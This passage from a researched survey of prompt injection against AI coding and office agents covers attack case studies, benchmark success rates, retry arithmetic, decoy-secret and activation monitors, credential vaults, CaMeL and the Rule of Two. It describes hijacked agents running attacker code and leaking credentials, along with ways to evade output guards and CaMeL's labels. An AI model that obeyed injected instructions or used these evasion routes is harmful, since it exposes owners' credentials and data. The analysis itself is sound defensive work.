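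Tenet had a commercial interest in a high figure. Riley (2026), in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*, reported the company's launch eight days after the post appeared, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says Tenet has released a tool against this attack. But the same report says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code, which would be serious even if the true rate were half as high.

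The attack probably worked so well because it fitted the task. A developer who asks an agent to fix errors expects it to follow repair advice, and installing a package is an ordinary repair, the kind of routine step Willison had worried about. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry called the underlying problem "technically not defensible" and declined to fix it, but began blocking one specific string. Rahman and Kim's paraphrases suggest that an attacker could get around such a filter by rewording the report.

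### Results for newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat reports the figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. They vary too much by setting for one overall rate to be of much use to a buyer. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

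Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites Anthropic's June card as reporting that attacks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Both figures are for adaptive attacks on coding agents, in which the attacker can change approach between attempts and had 200 attempts at each scenario. In February, the success rate against Opus 4.6 on coding was zero, so the June test was probably harder, and the two cards don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

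TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attacker typed the injection directly into the chat, but failed more often when it arrived through tools and outside content. An agent's credentials are mainly at risk from injections that arrive through tools and outside content.

In May 2026, Wizwand's public ranking *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed success rates of 29.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7 percent for Opus 4.6. These figures come from the same test, so they are easier to compare than those from different companies' system cards.

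The companies have since replaced several of these models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both appeared in September. OpenAI cautions in its card that, for its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same is true of an injection test in which no attack succeeds.

### What retries do to a low success rate

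An attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time can still be dangerous, because many attackers can try more than once. On a public repository where every new issue starts an agent, another attempt takes only a few minutes.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

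| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a company makes its model ten times harder to fool, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot when each attempt requires a new account or a person's attention, but much less when the attacker can automate the work.

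The risk implied by Fable 5's 0.41 percent depends on what that figure counts. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, it already includes the retries. The first reading seems more likely, because a share of scenarios that small would require a test with at least 240 scenarios.

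Real attempts are often not independent, however. If they had been for Opus 4.6, eight attempts at 17.8 percent each would have given the attacker a 79 percent chance of success, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Anthropic measured 78.6 percent after 200. Attacks probably succeeded early in some easy scenarios and failed every time in others. The two percentages would fit 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, although the number of scenarios may have been larger.

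In a mixture like this, an attacker is more likely to succeed by trying many agents than by trying one agent repeatedly. Suppose that an average rate of 1 percent means that one agent in a hundred always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends the injection 100 times to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1 percent chance of success. If he sends it once to each of 100 randomly chosen agents, the chance that at least one obeys is about 63 percent. Tenet's attack suits the second approach because, according to Muncaster, an attacker could put one finished payload into thousands of projects at once.

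An attacker can also do better than the formula predicts by changing the wording after each failure. Rahman and Kim's paraphrases succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, which by the formula gives an 89 percent chance of success in three attempts, but the researchers calculated 96 percent for three different wordings. An attacker who learns from the agent's responses may improve even faster. The October 2025 study of twelve defences used adaptive attackers, so it is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do than a test with a fixed list of attacks.

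Defenders can also limit retries. If a maintainer notices a strange issue and switches the agent off, the attacker gets no more attempts. This may be why Cline's attacker disguised and closed his issue within minutes.

### Decoy secrets and internal signals

An owner has to notice a failed attempt before they can stop the attacker. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested three ways to detect an agent that is giving up a credential. They describe their system as a research prototype.

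Their first method uses decoy secrets, also known as honeytokens. These are fake keys with no legitimate use, so if one appears in an agent's output, that is a sign of theft. The researchers generated decoys with the same format and character patterns as real keys and placed them where the model could read them. If the model can see m real keys and k decoys, a thief who picks one at random takes a decoy with probability k/(m + k). With one real key, nine decoys and a detector that recognises 99 percent of leaked decoys, the owner would catch the thief about 89 percent of the time. The protection disappears if something in the prompt shows which key is real, such as a note that it opens the customer database.

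Searching the output for decoys produced no false alarms in the researchers' main test, but it caught only 30 percent of the attacks, partly because an attacker can have the agent encode the key. Rahman and Kim measured this problem with a guard that searched outgoing data for the exact token. GPT-4o, which was told to disguise the token in most trials, leaked it in 57 percent of trials without the guard and 50 percent with it. An improved guard that reversed the expected encodings stopped all of these leaks, but it missed every leak that used a simple letter-substitution cipher Rahman and Kim had not prepared it for.

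Chauhan and Revankar's second method avoids this problem by checking the model before it writes anything. Their monitor reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the secret and the attacker's text. It measures how far the activations in the later layers are from their usual values on harmless prompts. A small neural network then flags differences that look like an attempt to get at a credential. The attacker's choice of encoding matters less because the agent has not yet encoded anything.

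On one model, Qwen 7B, the monitor scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8 percent of the time. Searching the output for the secret did so 73 percent of the time. In the main test, which used attacks from public benchmarks, the monitor alone caught 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.5 percent of harmless requests. All the methods together caught 94 percent of attacks, with false alarms on 1.8 percent of harmless requests.

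A false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent can still be a nuisance. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and one of them is an attack, the owner would get about 19 alarms, 18 of them false. An owner who has to investigate them all will probably start to ignore them, much as users of Claude Desktop stopped reading approval requests. The system could instead block every suspicious request automatically, but it would then refuse about 18 legitimate ones a day.

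The third method looks for secrets that leak a little at a time. It estimates how much each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. In 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, it detected 90 percent of the attacks without blocking anything harmless, while a filter that checked each turn separately detected 12 percent. It mostly missed attacks that ended early. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the system keeps its records between sessions.

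The activation monitor needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't add it, though the company that runs the model could. Without the monitor, the rest of the system caught 71 percent of the attacks in the main test.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers excluded credentials that pass through tool-call arguments, the values an agent fills in when it uses a tool. They call this a severe blind spot, and it includes the most important ways credentials leave a session. The agent in the Supabase demonstration put the stolen tokens into a database query, and Copilot committed its list of credentials to a pull request. A monitor that reads only the agent's replies to its user would have missed both leaks.

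Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking tool-call arguments for decoys before the program runs the call, but encoding could defeat that check as well. An owner can partly make up for this by using decoy keys that belong to a real but empty account, so that the service raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with one. The alarm works however the key left the session, because the thief has to decode it before using it. But by then the thief may have the real keys too, and the owner has to revoke them before the thief tries them.

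## Keeping the key out of the agent's reach: a tested credential vault

Decoy keys and monitors can alert an owner to credential theft, while a credential vault is meant to leave the agent with no key to steal. The vault stores the key outside the agent's reach and adds it to each request on the way to the service. This also protects the key from leaks that don't involve prompt injection.

### Secrets that leaked without an injection

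Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, used decoys to find out what happens to secrets in prompts when nobody attacks the agent. From July to November 2026, his team at Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, sent about two million prompts containing decoy secrets to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the secrets. The decoys included passwords, unique web links and, according to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could tell which prompt a thief had read and what route that prompt had taken.

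KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create their own users to keep their access. The thieves even got keys from requests that the provider had refused and never passed to a model. Moore infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived.

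In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts had been sent under Zero Data Retention. This is a provider's promise not to store prompts, and it does not stop an intruder from stealing them.

Other leaks required no break-in. Many applications send prompts through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many providers, often the cheapest. Some providers on one such router logged the prompts they received. A person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be collected or retained.

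This is strong evidence that secrets leak from prompts, because a key that existed in only one prompt can hardly have come from anywhere else. The evidence doesn't show how likely a leak is for a customer who deals directly with a large AI company. Dragos has not named the breached providers, so customers can't check whether they used one. OpenRouter, a large router, has since removed three providers and says the tests revealed no breach of its own systems.

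McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) advises replacing any key that someone may have pasted into a prompt. His employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that block such pastes, but the advice doesn't require them. It also applies to agents, because once a key enters the prompt, the agent sends it again with every later step.

The key doesn't have to come from a user, either. According to Udinmwen, the coding assistant that leaked passwords after failing to find its configuration file had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

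### How the vault handles a request

Kenney and colleagues describe and test Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product. With a GitHub token, it works as follows:

1. The owner stores the token in the vault and creates a connector, a record of the service's address and of where in a request the token belongs.
2. The agent receives the connector's identifier but not the token.
3. When the agent needs something from GitHub, its code names the connector and sends a request with no token in it.
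4. A trusted component outside the agent's sandbox checks the destination. If it matches the address in the connector, the component adds the token. A request to any other address goes out without it.
5. GitHub checks the token and answers, and the agent receives the response.

An attacker who controls the agent can make it print everything it can read and encode the output in any way, but the output won't contain the token.

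The researchers tested four properties of the design:

- **The agent can't see the key.** Its code can't find the key in environment variables, in the usual files or in the requests it prepares.
- **The key goes only to its own service.**
- **The sandbox has no cloud identity.** A program on a rented cloud machine can often obtain a temporary credential from an internal address called the metadata service. An agent that could do this might not need the vault's keys.
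- **The owner manages all keys in one place**, including their status and permissions.

### The sixteen probes

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, each with a single connector. One connector was for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other was for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

As a positive control, the researchers asked GitHub for the logged-in user's details. The request succeeded although their code supplied no token, so the vault must have added one. As negative controls, they sent requests to echo services, which send back whatever they receive. A leaked token would have appeared in the replies, but none did. They also called OpenAI's API with the GitHub connector attached, and the API replied that the request had no authentication. They needed both kinds of control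 because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

Other probes searched the sandbox itself. The researchers found nothing that looked like a credential in its 20 environment variables or in the file where Linux lists a program's variables. Attackers had used that kind of file to get keys from Copilot and Claude Code. The researchers also found nothing in 12 common locations for stored credentials, and their requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services got no response.

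All 16 probes had the expected security results, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED requires the key in the request's web address, but the connector was set to send it in a header, one of the labelled fields sent ahead of a request's content, so FRED replied that the key was missing. The mistake exposed nothing, and the researchers scored it separately from the security results. Because of it, the GitHub experiment is the only one in which a credential worked at its own service and appeared nowhere else.

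Sixteen probes by a product's own makers are a useful functional check, but a much weaker test than an attack by outsiders. The researchers acknowledge that the study was small and list many things they did not test. One is redirects, in which a service sends the caller to a different address. A poorly designed vault might add the key to the second request as well. They also did not test DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine a domain name points to, or what happens if an attacker takes over the approved service itself. Nor did they try to capture tokens during renewal or test the agent's browser tools.

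They did not examine the inside of the vault either, including its encryption, the separation between customers, its audit logs, administrators' access and the deletion of old keys. These matter because a vault holds many keys in one place. The paper cites an incident in June 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its site and advised those affected to replace them.

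The researchers also didn't test the vault with a hijacked agent. They suggest that the most valuable next experiment would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark on an agent that uses the vault.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

An attacker can still misuse the credentials through the agent. If injected text tells the agent to delete a repository and the GitHub token permits it, the request goes to the correct address and the vault adds the token as usual.

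Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
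| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| A connector is misconfigured | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean the vault prevents half of all injections or half of the damage. The high remaining scores for injection and excess permissions are the most believable figures in the table, because the researchers had a commercial reason to report lower ones. GitLost supports them, because a gateway kept the token away from the agent in that case and the private file still leaked.

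The vault also protects only the keys it holds. In the Supabase demonstration, the stolen tokens were ordinary data in a table. If the agent had connected to the database through a vault, it could still have read the tokens and copied them into the ticket.

Some credentials allow their holder to create others, which the thieves in Moore's study tried to do with the AWS keys. If a connector's credential has this permission, a hijacked agent could request a new key from the service and receive it in the response, outside the vault's control. An owner should remove this permission from any credential an agent uses, even if the agent never sees the credential.

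### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic offers vaults, still in beta, for agents that it runs on customers' behalf. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes two ways to supply a credential. A token for an MCP server is tied to that server's address, and Anthropic adds it when the agent connects there. For programs that read a key from an environment variable, the sandbox contains a meaningless placeholder. The program puts the placeholder in its request, and Anthropic replaces it with the real key as the request leaves.

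Printing the environment variables, as Guan's injected instructions made Claude do, would then reveal only placeholders. But the protection depends on where the placeholders are replaced with real credentials. A developer can limit replacement to approved hosts, which Anthropic strongly recommends, and to request headers. Without the second limit, placeholders in the request body are replaced too. If a hijacked agent then posted a GitHub comment containing the placeholder for its GitHub token, the published comment could contain the real token, because GitHub is an approved host. Anthropic warns that the body is more exposed than the headers because agents often assemble it from the material they are working on.

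The placeholder method has two other limits:

- Some programs exchange a stored key for a temporary session token. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox where the agent can read it. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the result in the vault.
- Some programs never send the key and use it to calculate a signature. AWS's standard method works this way, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. A developer therefore can't protect an ordinary AWS key with this method.

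When a developer replaces or deletes a credential in the vault, running sessions pick up the change without a restart. But deleting Anthropic's copy doesn't revoke the key at the service that issued it, so a stolen copy would stay usable, as Cline's old npm token did.

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by hi120ki, found that the model and the sandbox never receive the OAuth tokens used for MCP tools. It also found that Anthropic uses repository tokens to copy a project into the sandbox and embeds them in the settings git uses to reach the original repository. Git normally keeps these settings in a plain text file. Unless Anthropic protects that file, an agent with a shell could read the token, which would contradict the review's conclusion that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials.

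Customers who run the sandbox themselves can get similar protection from other companies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a firewall from the hosting company Vercel that adds credentials at the edge of the network. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, keeps the real key on the host machine and gives the agent a placeholder.

OpenAI gives similar advice but leaves more of the work to developers. Its *Sandbox security* tells them to keep other companies' credentials outside the agent's environment and, where possible, to send requests through a credential broker, which adds the secret to approved requests. It warns that a secrets manager does not protect a secret once the developer copies it into the environment, because code written by the agent can read it there.

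OpenAI also separates its own keys. The application's key, which can run models, stays outside the sandbox. The sandbox gets a restricted key that can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service. The agent can read this key, but a thief couldn't use it to run models at the owner's expense. This reduces the danger from the one credential that coding agents on CI runners needed.

OpenAI-hosted containers have no outbound network access by default. An administrator must approve destinations, and a developer must turn on access for each container. An agent in such a container could still find a secret left there, but would have fewer ways to send it out.

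### Narrowing what the key permits

A vault doesn't change a key's permissions at the service, so the owner still has to choose a narrow scope, such as a single GitHub repository. Kenney and colleagues also prefer each user's own login to a shared administrator token, so that the agent can reach only what that user can.

They recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent that sorts strangers' messages could use a read-only connector, while another session, started for a task the owner has chosen, uses one that can write. In Anthropic's system, a vault accepts only one active credential per MCP server, so a developer has to put the read and write tokens for the same server in different vaults and choose which vault to attach to each session. Attaching both is a mistake, because Anthropic uses the credential from whichever matching vault comes first. In sessions with several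 agents, every agent set up to use that server gets the same credential, so using a separate agent to read untrusted text doesn't by itself limit that agent's authority.

Credentials that expire quickly limit what a thief can do with a copy. Faisal reports that one of Moore's AWS keys was sent on 21 October, first used the next day and still in use three weeks later. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless to that thief. But it might not have stopped the attacker who used secrets from two of the breached providers almost immediately, according to KBY Technologies. The TanStack attackers needed only minutes to misuse a short-lived publishing credential.

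Token expiry gives much less protection against a hijacked agent when the credentials are in a vault. Services often issue a long-lived refresh token that can obtain new access tokens, so that users don't have to log in again. Anthropic can keep the refresh token in the vault and renew access automatically. This is safer than leaving the refresh token in the sandbox, but the agent keeps its access after each access token expires. To stop the misuse, the owner has to end the session or withdraw the credential.

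A token can also name the service it is meant for, so that other services reject it. The vault's destination check prevents the agent from sending a token to the wrong place, but a thief with a copy doesn't go through the vault. A restriction in the token still applies to him if the services check it. This is most useful when one login system issues tokens for many services, since a token stolen from a calendar would not work on the payroll system, although the thief could still use it on the calendar.

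Every authenticated request passes through the vault, so an owner can also check there what the agent is asking for. Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules outside the model that check the type of request, the exact address, the amount of data and the user's rights, with human approval for actions such as payments and deletions. A rule that allows only read requests would have blocked the repository deletion. It would give little protection with a database tool that accepts any SQL command through the same address, unless the rule could also interpret the command.

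## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted text: CaMeL and the Rule of Two

A credential vault can check where a request is going, but not whether the owner or a stranger's email prompted the agent to make it. Several designs try to track this. They assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and they limit the tool calls it can make after reading them.

### Two models, one without tools

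In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he called the controller, passes material between them.

If a user requests a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller shows it to the user. Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach a model that can act on them.

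Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and awkward to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove its protection. It also had a gap he had not noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out its plan correctly and sends the document to the attacker.

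### How CaMeL checks a call

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this gap and presents CaMeL, a system built to close it. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line.

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value made from other values inherits their restrictions. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, the usual rule is that only B and C may read text that draws on both (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and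 its labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose a company's owner asks her agent to email Dana the key for a map service, and says that Dana's address is in the onboarding document. An outside recruiter can edit that document, and he has added instructions to email the key to him. The privileged model sees only the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and it writes something like this:

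```
key = read_file("map-service-key")
notes = read_file("onboarding")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Dana's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=key)
```

On the first line, the interpreter labels the key with its permitted readers, the owner and Dana. On the second, it labels the notes as text that outsiders can edit. On the third, the quarantined model obeys the recruiter, but it can only return his address. On the fourth, the interpreter applies the email policy, which allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The recruiter may not read the key, so the interpreter refuses the call. If the document had led the model to return Dana's real address, the email would have gone out.

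If the recruiter had asked for the customer list instead, there would have been no tool call to block, because no line of the program reads that list. The attack in the Supabase demonstration would probably have failed in the same way, because a planner asked for the latest tickets would have written a query for the tickets and none for the token table.

A stricter policy could let the agent send email without approval only to trusted recipients, as in an example from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). An address that the quarantined model found in an email is untrusted even when it is correct, so the user has to approve any message to that address.

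CaMeL also reduces how far secrets spread. The company that hosts the privileged model never sees what the tools return, and the quarantined model can be a smaller one running on the user's own computer. In the map-service example, neither model receives the key, so a thief who copied prompts from a provider, as in Moore's study, would not find the key there.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

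The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. They wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review of the field, CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers regard this as outside what the system is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark incorrectly counted the quotation as following the attacker's instructions.

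CaMeL's drawbacks were greater in later tests. Garby and colleagues ran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policies on and off. The attack counts include only the runs that finished.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
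| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped about 99 percent of these attacks by itself. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. The policies stopped the remaining attacks, but with them on, the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks. The policies are still needed, because an attacker who knew they were off would concentrate on changing addresses and amounts within the plan.

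Two of the attacks that succeeded with the policies off show how a fixed plan can fail. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool the agent used.

Other researchers also found that agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. All three groups have developed rival designs, so they had some reason to look for CaMeL's weaknesses, but they are unlikely to have all found the same one by chance.

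Much of the drawback comes from having to plan before seeing the data. An agent normally reads a to-do list and then decides what to do next, but CaMeL's planner has to write the program before the list is opened, including the code that handles its contents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool's description before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

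Garby and colleagues also found two ways to leak a secret despite CaMeL's labels. The interpreter labels a variable when the program changes it, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a public variable unchanged. For example, a variable might start as "rich" and change only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable never gets a "secret" label, and the program can email it to anyone. The second leak is possible because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker who can't write the program would probably struggle to use either leak, but both weaken the claim that the design guarantees safety.

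### Extending the design

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent pass work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL with no policies set, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first agent read the database and the second summarised the result, and both kept to their plans. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which handled sending messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step to email an outside address.

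To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data separately. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with the new version.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the planner must foresee every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs with many fallback branches, averaging about 41 tool calls compared with five on AgentDojo. Their agent retained up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the program but could influence which branch it took.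 An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. A policy is little help here, because a click at the same point on the screen may close a notice or delete a file.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. The system built by Nikolaou and colleagues checks every path through the program before any tool runs. It could find, for example, that a plan disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval. The system then sends that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan.

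### The Rule of Two

Meta offers developers a rule that doesn't require a special interpreter. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should combine no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

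Meta applies the Rule of Two to an email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real data. The assistant could instead read all mail but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its combination of abilities during a session. It might begin by browsing the web without private data, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. It can't safely regain that ability in the same session because the text from the web is still in its prompt.

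An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, though in early November 2025 Meta's diagram of the rule labelled every combination of two "Safe". For example, an agent might read customers' comments on a shop's public help page and correct the page when they point out mistakes. It has no private data, so it has only two of the properties. But a stranger could post a comment that makes it replace the shop's phone number with his own, and customers who called him might read out their card details.

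Meta could reply that the help page is a sensitive system because customers trust it, which would bring the total to three. But a developer has to recognise the danger before classifying the page that way. Cline's issue-sorting agent posed the same problem, because its own permissions gave little sign that it could lead an attacker to the publishing tokens.

Meta describes the Rule of Two more carefully in its text than in its diagram. The text presents the rule as a way to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of an injection and says that developers still need least privilege.

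### When a person has to approve

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on a person when a task needs something their rules forbid. In 2023, Willison predicted the approval fatigue that later affected Claude Desktop users, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in Claude Code.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands.

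A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

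Some requests don't contain the information a person needs to judge them. The maintainer who assigned an issue to Copilot in Guan's attack could not see the hidden instructions. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, give the example of an agent that compares a confidential design with published research. A malicious paper contains instructions to install a comparison program, and the user sees an ordinary installation command, with no sign that the program will send the design to an attacker.

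The Flowsh system brings CaMeL-style labels to the shell. It runs each command in isolation, records which files and websites the command reads, and holds back any file change or web request that would break a policy. The user then decides whether to allow these effects, such as sending confidential data to a certain server. Compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line work. The agent's task completion rate was 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

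Kolluri and colleagues, also mainly at Microsoft, reduce the number of approval requests by letting a user approve a text instead of each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. But a user who misses a bad task approves it along with the others. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they seem to read the plans. This is some support for asking users less often, about larger decisions.

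### Filters or strict design

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". By that standard, a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks also fails, because attackers will look for an attack that gets through. He writes that if programmers had accepted a 1 percent failure rate against SQL injection, attackers would have broken into their systems almost at once.

The strongest evidence for his view comes from tests of adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent but let 28 percent through once attackers adapted to it. CaMeL held up better because it doesn't need to recognise an attack. Its interpreter won't send the map-service key to the recruiter, however he words his instructions.

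Developers who rely on stronger models and filters can cite the low success rate of attacks on newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each model without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so there were few successful attacks on the two newer models for CaMeL to prevent. The researchers warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

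These developers also have a good argument that strict designs limit useful work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, although the busiest programmers may have been the most likely to adopt it. Supporters of strict designs admit that the designs restrict agents. Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers behind the GitHub connector attack, co-wrote a 2025 paper on such designs. In a passage that Willison quotes, the paper says they deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

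Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure the usefulness an agent loses under such restrictions. Researchers compare the number of tasks a strict agent completes without human help with the number an unprotected agent completes when it can take every action freely. In practice, a careful owner would make the unprotected agent ask before each risky action. When Kolluri and colleagues counted those interruptions, a basic labelling system needed up to 1.5 times fewer on AgentDojo without completing fewer tasks.

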